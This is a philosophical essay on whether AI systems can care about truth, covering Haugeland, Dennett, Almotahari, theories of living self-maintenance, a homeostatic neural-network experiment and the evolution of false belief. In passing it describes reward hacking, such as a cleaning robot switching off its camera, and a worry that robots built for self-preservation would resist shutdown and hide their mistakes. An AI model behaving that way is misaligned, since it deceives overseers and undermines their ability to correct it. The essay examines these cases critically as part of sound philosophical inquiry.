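Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment builds on Haugeland. Reckoning is calculation with representations that a system receives as input, and Smith thinks AI is already very good at it. Judgment also requires deferring to the world those representations are supposed to describe.

In his Scientific American essay, he gives the example of seeing his coffee cup seem to leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe that it had. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that an earthquake had started. Because impossible things don't happen, he would assume he had made a mistake and try to find it. If no ordinary mistake explained the apparent leap, the fault might lie in his whole way of dividing the world into things and properties.

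Smith treats the leaping cup much as the chemist treats the low reading. Both first look for ordinary errors and are willing to question the framework itself if necessary.

Smith has to distinguish how the cup seems from how it is, use the real cup to settle the matter, and correct whatever went wrong. None of this puts him in danger, since failing would only leave him with a false belief about a cup. It therefore doesn't seem to require the real-world threats he demands.

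If the threat is to the person's beliefs about the cup, which the world can show to be false, the requirement follows from Smith's account, but any system that feedback can correct is vulnerable in that sense. If the threat is to something the person cares about, getting the cup right, the requirement also follows, but only because the person already cares. If Smith means that the world must be able to injure or punish the system, he needs a further argument, and the cup example doesn't provide one.

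Smith's account also suggests that personal stakes can hinder judgment as well as help it. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his description of judgment as "dispassionate" thought, by which he meant thought that is fair and open-minded but still committed to the world. Smith calls the right attitude "dispassionate passion", and a threat to the thinker's own interests can make it harder to be dispassionate. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, because she could lose money if she rules against it.

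Smith still has a good reason to demand that it matter to the system whether it gets things right, because something has to make it look for the mistake when the cup seems to leap. But this supports the first premise of the argument from vulnerability, that errors must matter to the system, and not the second, that they can matter only by harming it.

### A laboratory without a chemist

Suppose a program runs the flask experiment by itself. It detects the lost weight, weighs the flask again, tests the seal and rewrites its weighing procedure. After hundreds of failures, it proposes a theory on which burning destroys a little mass, and designs an experiment that could refute that theory too. Its behaviour, at least, meets every requirement Haugeland sets for the chemist. His defenders can argue in several ways that something is still missing.

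Haugeland's defenders can say that the program never insisted on anything, because it was only running its code. But a scrupulous chemist may be unable to bring herself to fake a reading, and nobody concludes that she doesn't care. If the defenders reply that she could still reject her standards after reflection, we can imagine that the program can revise its standards too. They would then have to explain why her revision is responsible and the program's is mere processing, which Haugeland's contrast between obeying and refusing doesn't explain.

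They can also say that the program loses nothing by giving up the theory. For the chemist, being free to give up her framework is a burden. Lemelin quotes Haugeland calling it "the most onerous of burdens". The program has no career or reputation, and if its theory fails, it starts on the next one.

But having a lot to lose can make people worse at responding to evidence. A professor who has built forty years of work on the old law has more to lose than a student who arrived last month, and so more reason to explain the bad readings away. If the student gives up the law easily because the evidence is against it, she does not care less about the truth than the professor does. When the professor gives it up, we have better evidence that she cares, as with the forecaster who bets her savings, but the potential loss is not part of commitment itself.

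Lemelin's reply is more radical. He rejects what he calls "additive" views, on which a machine could first acquire the skills of reading and reasoning and then have a self or some concern added. He thinks caring transforms every skill it is part of. On his view, a person reading and a machine processing text are not doing the same thing in different ways, unlike birds and aeroplanes, which both fly. He holds that a language model has no access to the objects a thinker cares about getting right, however good its sentences are.

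This protects Haugeland's claim that machines fail to understand from every result a machine could produce. But Haugeland admired science because its claims risk being proved wrong, and he distrusted astrology because its claims don't. If nothing a machine did could count against his own claim, his objection to astrology applies to it too.

A defender can reply that the claim is philosophical and was never meant to be tested by experiment, but the literature on Haugeland already contains an objection to this. His account fits thought about things in the world, such as flasks and cells, much better than it fits thought about thought, which includes his own theory. That theory has no instruments and no readings that might come out wrong. If it is still genuine thinking, then not all genuine thinking runs the risks he describes, and he would need to explain why a machine's thinking must.

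Another reply to Haugeland comes from computational neuroscience. Sensory systems evolved, and still develop, in environments with stable statistical patterns. The standards that determine which objects a creature can represent may reflect those patterns. For instance, a brain adapted to a world where cups stay on tables would treat a leaping cup as a probable error. Such mechanisms could help explain the commitment to standards that Haugeland thought no computational account of the brain could capture.

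An obvious objection is that being tuned to a standard is not the same as being committed to it. The proposed answer is that people can also represent things self-consciously, knowing that they are doing so. This describes what would make commitment possible in a brain, but not what commitment is. Still, if the proposal is right about brains, it is hard to see why a machine that had learned from similar patterns and could examine its own representations would have to lack what brains have.

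Haugeland's wording of the fifth step raises a further problem, because it requires the deeper responsibility only sometimes and in some people. Most working chemists never face the collapse of chemistry, and some would probably refuse to accept it if they did. They count as thinkers partly because they belong to a practice in which others would accept the collapse. The program belongs to that practice too, at least in the sense that chemists use and check its results. To exclude the program, a defender of the argument has to show that it lacks even ordinary responsibility, which it appears to have.

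Haugeland treated the deeper commitment as something each person takes on alone. Some of his readers think instead that people take it on together and hold one another to it through resentment, gratitude, guilt and trust. If the chemist fakes a reading, her colleagues can resent it, and she can feel guilty. On this view, the program would need to be something that people could sensibly blame, and it would matter whether the program is vulnerable to sanction.

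### Promises and penalties

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that machines of the usual kind are not vulnerable in this way. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he describes once challenging his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract with you on its own behalf, not for a human owner. The problem he had in mind was making a robot that deserved the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not getting it to understand the clauses.

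Dennett says robots are like Superman, "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise." If a robot broke its word, we could lock it up, but confinement would hardly inconvenience it. Taking it apart wouldn't kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. Dennett illustrates this by imagining that people were backed up every week. Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday, be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy, and enjoy a video of the dive.

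His conclusion is about whether others can rely on a machine's word. To apply it to caring about truth, we would have to assume that only a speaker who can be punished for a falsehood cares about avoiding it. We shouldn't assume this, because a witness with full immunity can still care about telling the truth.

Suppose a witness saw a van hit a cyclist. She is immune even from a charge of perjury, and she is about to move abroad under a new name, so nobody will be able to reproach her either. She spends an evening going over what she saw. In court she says she is sure about the van but not about the colour of the traffic light, because she wants the court to get it right. She cares about the truth, although nobody can punish her for getting it wrong.

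The jury may still doubt her, because it can't observe her motives and knows she faces no penalty for lying. Another witness, who faces ten years in prison for perjury, may be easier to believe even if he cares only about staying out of prison. Caring about the truth depends on what a speaker wants, and an audience judging her credibility may have little evidence of that. Real grants of immunity usually leave the penalty for perjury in place, which makes sense if courts can't tell which witnesses care about the truth.

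Penalties are also only one source of credibility. People rely on a tide table because earlier tables were right. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed*, a blog reply to Dennett, objects that it would be bleak if we could trust only those we can imprison or execute, and asks whether morality has no other grounds. It also expresses the hope that conscious machines would find virtue to be its own reward. This hope isn't an argument, but the immune witness does have that kind of reason to tell the truth.

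Dennett says that artificial agents could in principle be as autonomous as any person, and he doesn't claim that only the vulnerable can be agents. Their invulnerability is also a matter of design, since he allows that they could be specially made to share our mortality, though this provision might be waived. He advises building tools instead of artificial colleagues, licensing and bonding the people who operate them, and penalising manufacturers who overlook flaws. Threatening operators and manufacturers in this way could make a machine's answers more reliable without making the machine care about anything.

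He says that locking up a robot would be a real punishment only if its makers had first given it "artificial wanderlust" that it couldn't switch off. Likewise, prison punishes only people who want to be elsewhere, and a fine hurts only those who want the money for something. A sanction works by threatening what someone already cares about, so vulnerability to sanctions cannot be what makes caring possible, though fear of punishment might teach a person to care about one more thing.

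If harm means sanction, the second premise of the argument from vulnerability looks false, because the immune witness's errors matter to her although nobody can punish her for them. The third premise, that errors cannot harm a reward-trained system, may well be true in this sense of harm, but it cannot support the argument's conclusion without the second.

### Getting things right for a listener

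In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, the philosopher Mahrad Almotahari (2025) thinks that a good speaker wants to get things right for the person she is talking to. He calls this attitude discursive respect. A speaker has it if she is disposed to give proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. She lacks it if, for example, she asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then walks off as soon as he starts to explain, saying that she was only curious.

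He calls a speech act an assertion, in a strict sense, when it passes on knowledge the way people do when they give their word. He argues that this requires being able to cooperate with a listener, and that cooperation requires discursive respect, which present language models cannot have. He concludes that they cannot make assertions. An airport computer that announces a departure may tell passengers something true, but on this view they learn it roughly the way they learn the time from a clock.

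The argument depends mostly on the claim that language models can't have discursive respect, which he defends indirectly. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, one party's respect obliges the other to return it, because if you do your part and I don't do mine, I am taking advantage of you. So if a language model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same. I owe you an apology or an explanation if I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is in the middle of an answer, so it had no such respect for me.

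Almotahari suggests that the model lacks "a kind of dignity-conferring vulnerability". Disrespect can make a person "feel small" or threaten her cherished understanding of herself, and he suggests that the creatures to whom we owe discursive respect are those that can be harmed in this way. This vulnerability is not bodily, and it differs from vulnerability to sanction because a person can feel small when nobody is punishing her. He offers the suggestion cautiously, as one possibility among many, and says that a machine with this vulnerability would be capable of cooperative speech.

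The Stoic astronomer from the previous section is a good test of it. Suppose you ask him when the next eclipse will be. He works through the night to get the answer right for you, and you leave before he finishes. He doesn't feel hurt or belittled, because such things can't distress him. Do you owe him an apology?

If you owe him discursive respect in return, then a speaker can deserve it without being vulnerable to this kind of harm. If you don't, then he had discursive respect for you while you owed him none, so we can't infer that a chatbot lacks respect from the fact that we owe it none. Either way, we can't infer that a speaker lacks respect from the fact that it can't be harmed in this way.

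Most people judge that closing the browser tab wrongs nobody because they already believe there is nobody to wrong, so this judgment also gives the argument less independent support than it seems to. Someone who suspected that the chatbot was really trying to help might hesitate. Almotahari compares users who feel they should be polite to chatbots with players who dislike hurting animals in a video game while knowing that the animals aren't real. That explanation may be right, but it assumes that the chatbot is like the animals in the game, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

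He also has a more direct reason for doubt, because the basic training of language models rewards plausible continuations of text whether or not they are true. Training on checkable answers partly corrects for this, but only tests can show how much.

In the last part of the paper, Almotahari argues that a speaker without discursive respect doesn't understand what truth is. He borrows a chess analogy from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could correctly sort final positions into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, wouldn't fully grasp what winning is. Similarly, someone who grasps what it is for a sentence to be true knows how to use truth as a guide to what to say. Almotahari argues that language models don't know how to do this because it requires discursive respect, which they lack.

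But someone can know what players are trying to do without trying to do it. A chess arbiter understands what winning is without wanting either side to win. Almotahari himself says that bullshitters, in Frankfurt's sense, know how truth ought to govern speech but are indifferent to it. He could answer that human bullshitters are able to respect their listeners, while language models are not. But then the argument about understanding would depend on the earlier argument from the browser tab.

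Even if his argument succeeded, it would not show that machines don't care about truth. A doctor may read about a rare disease only because a patient has asked about it. She has discursive respect for the patient, but she may want the truth only as a means of helping. A hermit who spends years on a geometry problem and never intends to tell anyone the answer has no listener to respect, yet he may care about the truth more than she does.

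## The argument from living bodies that must keep themselves alive

Even with no listener, the hermit working on his geometry problem has a body that will die if he goes too long without eating. One tradition in biology and philosophy holds that anything matters only because of needs like this, since things can go well or badly only for a being that must act to keep existing. On this view, a machine that is equally safe whether its answers are right or wrong has no such need, so nothing matters to it, including truth.

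The tradition owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) starts from metabolism. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, which it does without any activity. An animal constantly replaces its matter by eating, breathing and excreting, and it lasts only as long as this exchange continues. Jonas concluded that an organism has to keep itself in existence from moment to moment, which gives it needs and a concern for its own continuation.

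He used the same idea against early theorists of feedback, who had compared a torpedo steering towards a ship with an animal chasing its prey. A torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an animal must keep its metabolism going or it soon ceases to exist.

The contrast with machines is imperfect because tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, nearly stop their metabolism for years, and revive when they get wet. A defender of Jonas can say that a dried tardigrade has no concerns until it revives. But then being able to switch a machine off safely doesn't show that it has no concerns while it is on.

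### Organisms that produce and regulate themselves

Later writers tried to say exactly what living things do that torpedoes don't. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes proteins and fats, these form a membrane and the channels through it, and the membrane keeps the inside of the cell in the state it needs to make more proteins and fats. Each part depends on the others, and the cell makes them all. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wick.

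In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) derive from this a minimal standard of right and wrong that no designer or observer has to choose. For a system that makes itself, the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production can't explain why a little less food is a little worse for an organism, because self-production is all or nothing. A starving cell that is still making its parts meets the standard as fully as a well-fed one. He argued that an organism must also be adaptive, meaning that it can detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them.

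The philosopher Evan Thompson called the result sense-making. He pointed out that sugar is food for a bacterium that swims towards it and lives on it. Whether sugar is food depends on what the bacterium needs and is not part of the sugar's chemistry.

This explains how sugar can be good *for* a bacterium without anyone deciding that it is. It is less clear that the sugar matters *to* the bacterium. The asbestos in the earlier example was bad for the family, but they didn't care about it or do anything about it. A thermostat acts to keep a temperature within limits, but its existence doesn't depend on that temperature. Thompson's bacterium needs sugar and acts on that need, but the argument doesn't explain why the two together should amount to caring when neither does alone.

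### Where a machine's goals come from

The biologist Johannes Jaeger uses this account of life to argue that AI systems aren't agents. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) says that an organism's primary goal is to keep making itself, and that nobody gave it this goal. An algorithm depends on instructions, objectives and data that people supply. A self-driving car may pick its own route, but it does so for someone who wants to get somewhere. Jaeger thinks that language models, likewise, can complete text but will never set goals of their own.

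A system can have goals that nobody tried to give it. The game-playing agent described earlier, which learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, had a goal that none of its designers chose. Jaeger could reply that this goal still came from training that people designed. But an infant's wish for milk also came from an outside source, millions of years of natural selection. If the wish is still the infant's own, an outside origin is not enough to make a goal somebody else's.

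Jaeger's better answer is that the infant's body is now making and repairing the system that wants milk, while a language model does nothing to maintain its chips or parameters. This difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on self-production rather than on who set the goal. Jaeger then has to show that caring, and not just life, requires self-production.

Living things don't always put survival first either. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice as benefiting offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a curious exception. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds they wanted to save for science. Their bodies' needs may have helped make them able to care about anything, but did not determine what they cared about most.

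### From staying alive to caring about truth

Even if some things matter to any organism because it has to stay alive, we still need a reason to think that truth is one of them. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a bacterium swimming towards food can fail by running into danger, but it is too simple to have a wrong model of the world. They reserve the word "cognitive" for agents complex enough to be mistaken about the world. Such agents can also revise their models when their expectations fail.

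With this addition, the argument runs as follows.

1. An organism must act to go on existing, so some things matter to it.
2. A complex organism acts on a model of the world, and the model can be wrong.
3. A wrong model can kill it, so it matters to the organism whether the model is right.
4. The organism therefore cares about truth.

Even if natural selection favours true models (a question for the next section), the fourth step doesn't follow. A hare needs to know where the fox is to avoid being eaten, so it may value the truth about the fox only as a means, which is not enough for caring about truth.

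According to the argument from reward, machines trained on reward value truth only as a means to reward. The same objection applies to an animal that wants only to live, because it would value truth only as a means to survival. A critic who uses both this argument and the argument from living bodies has to explain how some living things came to value truth as more than a means, and why no reward-trained system could do the same.

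The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, has tried to explain how having needs could lead a system to care about truth. In *Mentoring the Machines*, an interview on the podcast Into the Impossible, he argues that thinking requires a body that makes itself and so has "real needs". He says such a system cares about information because it is constantly taking care of itself, and that only such a system could come to care about "the true, the good, or the beautiful".

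Vervaeke calls the link between need and information "relevance realization". No creature can examine all the information available to it, so it has to ignore most of it without checking. His essay *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* gives the example of learning that today will be windy. Someone who plans to sail will draw different conclusions from this than someone who plans to stay in and watch films. Vervaeke thinks a creature's goals and needs determine which of a fact's countless implications are worth drawing, since logic alone does not.

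But according to the essay, this process also makes people prone to self-deception. Attention is selective, and something striking can hold our attention while we stop caring whether it is real. Vervaeke thinks people therefore need practices, and communities that support them, to correct how they pay attention. One part of his 2025 lecture on the limits of language models, *What AI Can Never Be*, is titled "Caring About How You Care: The Core of Rationality".

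On Vervaeke's own account, then, bodily need produces selective attention, which can lead towards the truth or away from it. Care about truth comes from a further discipline, which people learn partly from one another, rather than from the need itself. The body could still be a precondition for learning that discipline, but to show this, Vervaeke would need to explain why a system without bodily needs could not learn to examine and correct its own attention.

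In the interview, he wants machines to care mainly because developers may not be able to control them by programming alone. He compares making machines care about truth and goodness to raising children, which offers no guarantees. The difficulty of control is a reason to hope for machines that care, but it doesn't show that only a self-making system could care. The comparison with children also gives little support to the idea that caring requires danger, because parents who want a child to care about getting things right usually protect her from the worst results of her mistakes.

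### A network that depends on its own classifications

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio and the Google researcher Hartmut Neven describe an experiment that builds some of these ideas into a working program. They start from homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal state within the limits it needs to survive. They wanted a learner whose ability to think would depend on the things it was thinking about. They compare it to a drinker who has to tell coffee from beer while using both to regulate how alert he is.

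Their learner is a small neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Its learning rate sets how much each error changes its parameters. The network hardly learns if the rate is too low, but if the rate is too high, each new example can undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

In the experiment with digits, recognising a digit from 0 to 4 can lower this rate, and recognising one from 5 to 9 can raise it. The network can accept or refuse the effect, which the researchers compare to eating something or leaving it on the plate.

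Suppose the learning rate is 0.005 and the network classifies the next image as an 8. The network must then choose whether to raise the rate by 0.0005. The program trains two simulated versions of the network on recent images with their correct labels, one at 0.0055 and the other at 0.005, and measures how many each then classifies correctly. The network adopts the higher rate only if the version trained at that rate does better. If the network had classified the image as a 3, the program would have tested 0.0045 instead. In the researchers' example settings, the choice comes up once every 100 images, and the test uses up to 100 recent ones.

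The researchers compared this homeostatic network with two controls, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. The second control shows what can happen when the rate changes without regulation.

They also changed the task during training by having the program swap the labels of two of the ten classes on every image. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, the correct label for a picture of a 0 became 9. Since 0 lowers the learning rate and 9 raises it, the swap also reversed the effects associated with the two kinds of picture. The researchers varied the number of swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images) and averaged their results over 20 replicates.

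With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate and stayed close up to about 10 swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps per epoch, when the labels changed after every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell to near chance, about 10% with ten classes. The homeostatic network kept learning and was far more accurate. The random network's results varied widely between runs.

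The homeostatic network also settled on different learning rates for different amounts of change. In another test, the researchers alternated calm periods with "stormy" ones full of swaps. The homeostatic network recovered quickly when a storm began and had the best average accuracy across calm and stormy periods. It raised its learning rate in storms but mostly failed to lower it afterwards, which may explain why it did relatively poorly in later calm periods.

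Man and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only two sets of small, simple images and reused the same images throughout, so the labels changed but the network never had to deal with a new kind of picture. They also did not compare their method with standard optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each change during training. They argue that methods relying on past changes are a poor fit when the task keeps shifting, but without the comparison we don't know how their network would perform against one trained with a standard optimiser.

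The constant-rate network kept a rate that suited calm conditions, while the homeostatic network could move to a higher one. The controls also leave open whether a network fixed at that higher rate from the start would have coped with 500 swaps just as well.

### Care or a useful feedback loop

According to Man and colleagues, accurate recognition is "desirable to the agent itself", because a mistake can lead it to mispredict what an object will do to it. Their published pseudocode, an outline of the program, does not quite work that way, since the label the network predicts determines the effect on its learning rate, even when the label is wrong. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it tests a higher rate, and if the test goes well, it gets exactly that rate. The 3 never has its intended effect of lowering the rate.

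In this outline, a wrong classification mainly causes the network to test a rise in its learning rate instead of a fall. The self-test then rejects the change if it doesn't help. Another useful control would be a network that changed its learning rate in a random direction but kept the self-test. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the self-test and not from the consequences of classifying digits.

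The self-test also uses the correct labels, so the standard of correctness comes from outside the network. After 0 and 9 swap labels, the network learns to call an oval "nine" because that is its new label. Like the quiz program from the first section, it can be no more accurate about the world than whoever marks its answers.

In one respect the network comes closer to caring about truth than the hare does. The hare needs accurate beliefs to survive, whereas the network changes its internal state, the learning rate, only when doing so makes it more accurate. But the constant-rate network also trains to match the correct labels, and lacks only a way to adjust its learning rate. It is hard to believe that being able to adjust this one number would take it from caring about nothing to caring about truth.

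The experiment gives some evidence that control over its own learning can make a learner more accurate when its surroundings change quickly. This result concerns only accuracy, and vulnerability did not always improve it. When the labels stayed the same, the most accurate network was the one whose classifications could not affect it.

### Simulated need and real need

A common objection to this kind of experiment is that a simulated need is not a need. A program can simulate a drought in complete detail without drying out any fields, and a game character's hunger meter can reach zero without anyone going hungry.

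Man and colleagues accept part of this objection and use it against earlier work. They mention Di Paolo's simulated robots, which steered towards light and recovered that ability after he inverted their vision. They complain that such systems merely followed instructions to keep arbitrary numbers within a range. The numbers were labelled "homeostatic", but the systems did not depend on them to function.

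Their network does depend on its learning rate. The number is the rate at which this network learns, not the learning rate of an imaginary creature, and if it falls too low, the network really does stop learning. Larger systems also depend on real chips, electricity and a particular set of parameters to do anything, so damage to a chatbot's parameters is as real as damage to a bridge.

The reply refutes the claim that nothing real is at stake in a program, but a system can really depend on something without needing it. A bridge depends on its cables, but it doesn't matter to the bridge whether they hold. If a company would withdraw a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, the chatbot's continued use depends on its accuracy, but the chatbot may do nothing in response. On Di Paolo's account, a system has to regulate itself in relation to conditions it can't survive. The homeostatic network does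 regulate itself, but nothing in the experiment corresponds to death, since a network with a bad learning rate just performs badly until the run ends.

Jaeger's deeper reason for thinking that no such program could have needs is that its software is separate from its hardware. Engineers design computers to keep the two as separate as possible, so that the same machine can run any program. A cell has no such separation. Its genes carry instructions for making the enzymes it needs to read those genes, and the enzymes can fold into the right shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production, which he says researchers have long known, but he denies that the simulation would be alive. He also thinks that putting the software in a robot would not help, because it would still be separate from the body.

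Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. A digital computer has to suppress small physical fluctuations in its circuits because they would corrupt the program. In a living brain, he argues, such fluctuations help produce thought and action. He compares a digital program to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, so anything else that glowed would work as well as fire.

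But living things also suppress fluctuations. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it and repair much of the damage that gets through. Kiefer would say, correctly, that this control is incomplete, but that makes the difference between living things and machines one of degree. Neither he nor Jaeger explains why separating software from hardware should matter to *caring*. Separation makes a program easy to copy and restore, so, as Dennett pointed out, a machine may lose little when someone destroys its body. That affects how much the machine has to lose, but the dying mathematician's concern for her proof doesn't depend on any benefit to her body.

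Even if these arguments are right, they apply only to programs on digital computers, and a different kind of machine might still care. Kiefer thinks hardware whose physical fluctuations carried out the computation directly might support real motivation. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

### Whether a lack of needs explains reward hacking

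Kiefer also claims that his view predicts reward hacking in AI systems that have no motivation of their own. His example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when its sensors register no mess. It can get the reward by tidying up, but also by staying out of messy rooms or switching off its camera.

Kiefer admits that people also exploit reward, for example by taking a drug that produces pleasure without the success or safety that pleasure usually accompanies. But a person can have reasons to resist, and we regard addiction as a disorder. An agent that works purely for reward has no reason to do anything else. Kiefer therefore expects it to exploit its reward more as it becomes more capable and understands itself better.

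A designer might try to prevent this by giving the agent a homeostatic goal, such as keeping certain quantities close to healthy values. Kiefer thinks such an agent might avoid its own destruction, and that a goal with a target is less dangerous than one with no upper limit. He still thinks this isn't enough, because a fixed program would govern everything the agent did, whereas living things can change what governs them. People change their habits, and researchers have produced lasting changes even in fear responses that seem innate.

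He explains this by saying that living things have a basic tendency towards entropy, here meaning roughly variety and openness to different states. He thinks this tendency drives curiosity and generally keeps living agents from settling into reward hacking.

Reward hacking is weak evidence for this view, because a simpler explanation also predicts it. The cleaning robot's score measures what its sensors register, not how clean the room is, so any effective way of raising the score may lead to switching off the camera. We can explain this without knowing whether the robot has inner motivation. Addiction also shows that being alive doesn't prevent reward hacking, although Kiefer could say that being alive makes recovery possible. His prediction that capable agents will exploit their reward applies to reward-seeking systems. Whether training with reward produces such systems is the question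 at issue in premise 4, the claim that reward-trained systems aim only at reward.

Kiefer also disagrees with much of the tradition that began with Jonas. He doesn't think self-preservation is the essence of agency, and describes selfishness as something life has learned. He accepts that, by his standard, plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings, because both have the basic kind of motivation that makes values possible. He says this shows that his account leaves out specific values. Truth is one of them, and plankton presumably have no interest in it.

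### The cost of building machines that can be harmed

If caring about truth required a body at risk, developers who wanted machines to care about it would have to build machines that errors could harm. Man and colleagues question their own approach by asking what could possibly go wrong with "robots optimized for self-preservation". A robot that needed to survive might resist being switched off. It might also hide its mistakes from anyone who could switch it off because of them, so the need to survive, which was supposed to make it care about truth, would give it a reason to deceive.

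They propose giving such machines more feelings, a solution Man and Damasio first suggested in 2019. A robot that could understand other beings' feelings of self-interest might have empathy and hold back from harming them. That may be so, but people have feelings and empathy and still lie to protect themselves. The researchers also mention a nearer risk, that networks like theirs could make recommendation systems so responsive to our changing moods and tastes that the systems would be hard to escape.

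Kiefer also discusses the worry about self-interested machines. He thinks we can at least address it, because it only makes sense to try to teach values to something that can have them. He considers it more dangerous to trust a system that merely appears to have values.

Training would also harm machines that their own mistakes could harm, because it involves a great many mistakes. Such machines would have a claim on the people who trained them, and developers could copy them thousands of times. Nobody worries about the networks that Man and colleagues gave a new set of labels every hundred images, which is right if those networks could not be harmed. But a researcher who says that accuracy was desirable to the network itself should be less sure that the experiment did it no harm.

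## Whether being harmed by error teaches truth or only survival

A hare that mistakes a fox for a bush may be killed. But the harm depends on what the hare does, whatever it believes, and a false belief can lead to the right action. This challenges the idea that harm pushes creatures towards the truth. The argument from living bodies relies on that idea, as does the view that creatures came to care about getting things right because errors hurt them.

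### A hare with two decisions

Suppose a hare hears a rustle in the grass. If there is a fox and the hare stays, it loses 100 units of fitness, meaning its prospects of surviving and breeding. If there is no fox and it runs, it loses 1 unit through spent energy and lost feeding time. For simplicity, it loses nothing by running when there is a fox.

If the probability of a fox is p, the expected loss is 100p from staying and 1 − p from running. Running is better when 100p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above 1/101 (just under 1%). At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 2 from staying and 0.98 from running, so the hare should run, even though there will be no fox 49 times out of 50.

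Two hares could follow this policy with very different beliefs. An accurate hare judges the probability of a fox correctly and runs whenever it is above 1/101. A nervous hare exaggerates the odds a hundredfold and runs whenever it thinks a fox is more likely than not. When the true probability is 2%, the odds are 1 to 49, but the nervous hare takes them to be 100 to 49, a probability of 67%.

The nervous hare takes true odds of 1 to 100 (a probability of 1/101) to be even, but it runs on exactly the same occasions as the accurate hare. Foxes will catch the two equally often, so this danger does not cause natural selection to favour the accurate one.

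The difference shows when the hare uses the same belief to decide something else, such as whether to abandon the field for the season. Leaving when there is no fox means a loss of 40, because the grazing is good, and staying when there is one means a loss of 60. The hare should leave only if the probability of a fox is above 40%. If the true probability is 2%, the accurate hare stays, with an average loss of 1.2. The nervous hare believes the probability is 67%, so it leaves, with an average loss of 39.2. It would leave whenever the true probability was above 1/151.

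The nervous hare could compensate by leaving only when it thinks the probability of a fox is above 98.5%. If it made a suitable adjustment for every decision, it would do as well as the accurate hare, but its exaggerated figure would then work as a code for the true one. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. Once the owner works this out, she allows for the ten minutes and the trick stops working. If the nervous hare's belief is simply "fox", with no degrees, it cannot compensate, because a 2% chance and a 60% chance look the same to it.

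The hare also learns poorly from harm. When it runs, it usually doesn't find out whether there was a fox. When it stays and the fox catches it, it dies and learns nothing further, though such deaths can change which hares breed.

### Caution without false belief

Error management theory, developed by the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, holds that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, natural selection can favour a bias towards the less harmful one, even if this increases the total number of mistakes. McKay and Dennett list biases that fit the theory. People tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and they overestimate the danger from snakes and the chance that food is contaminated.

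McKay and Dennett point out that such behaviour may not involve any false belief. People look before they cross a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. If they had to guess whether a car was coming, and would die if they guessed wrong either way, they might well guess that it wasn't. They look because looking takes little effort, and their belief that a car *might* be coming is true. Similarly, an animal that refuses a strange berry need not believe that the berry is poisonous. It can follow a rule of avoiding berries when in doubt, as the accurate hare does with rustles.

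Perception may be a better place to look for useful errors, because an animal can't easily decide to see things differently. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because it runs sooner. The commenter also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases, in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. But Peacocke's animal has the same problem as the nervous hare, because if it sees every distance that way, it will jump only 20 feet to cross a 30-foot stream.

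McKay and Dennett then ask whether any false beliefs are adaptive in their own right. To qualify, a belief must have been regularly useful in the evolutionary past, not just by luck. It must be a real belief, which a cautious policy could not replace, and the benefit must come from the false belief itself, not from a system that produces false beliefs as a side effect. Of the candidates they examine, including delusions and religious belief, they conclude that only positive illusions qualify. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, such as a patient's inflated view of her chances of recovery, which may itself help her recover.

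Even this conclusion is disputed. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, doubts that positive illusions meet the conditions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also find the case for positive illusions weak, but think useful false beliefs are common elsewhere, since evolution should make beliefs accurate only as far as accuracy helps. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett try to take a position between critics who see no convincing cases and critics who see them everywhere.

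The participants in this exchange disagree about how often danger produces false beliefs, though none of them thinks it guarantees true ones. One clear case of a useful illusion would show that harm can lead a creature away from the truth as well as towards it.

### Fitness against truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further. His interface theory of perception compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps someone use a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. According to *Objects of consciousness*, which Hoffman wrote with Chetan Prakash, the lion we see is likewise an adaptive symbol, and whatever causes us to see it almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion. The paper also includes the objection that when a tiger is charging at you, seeing the truth helps you survive.

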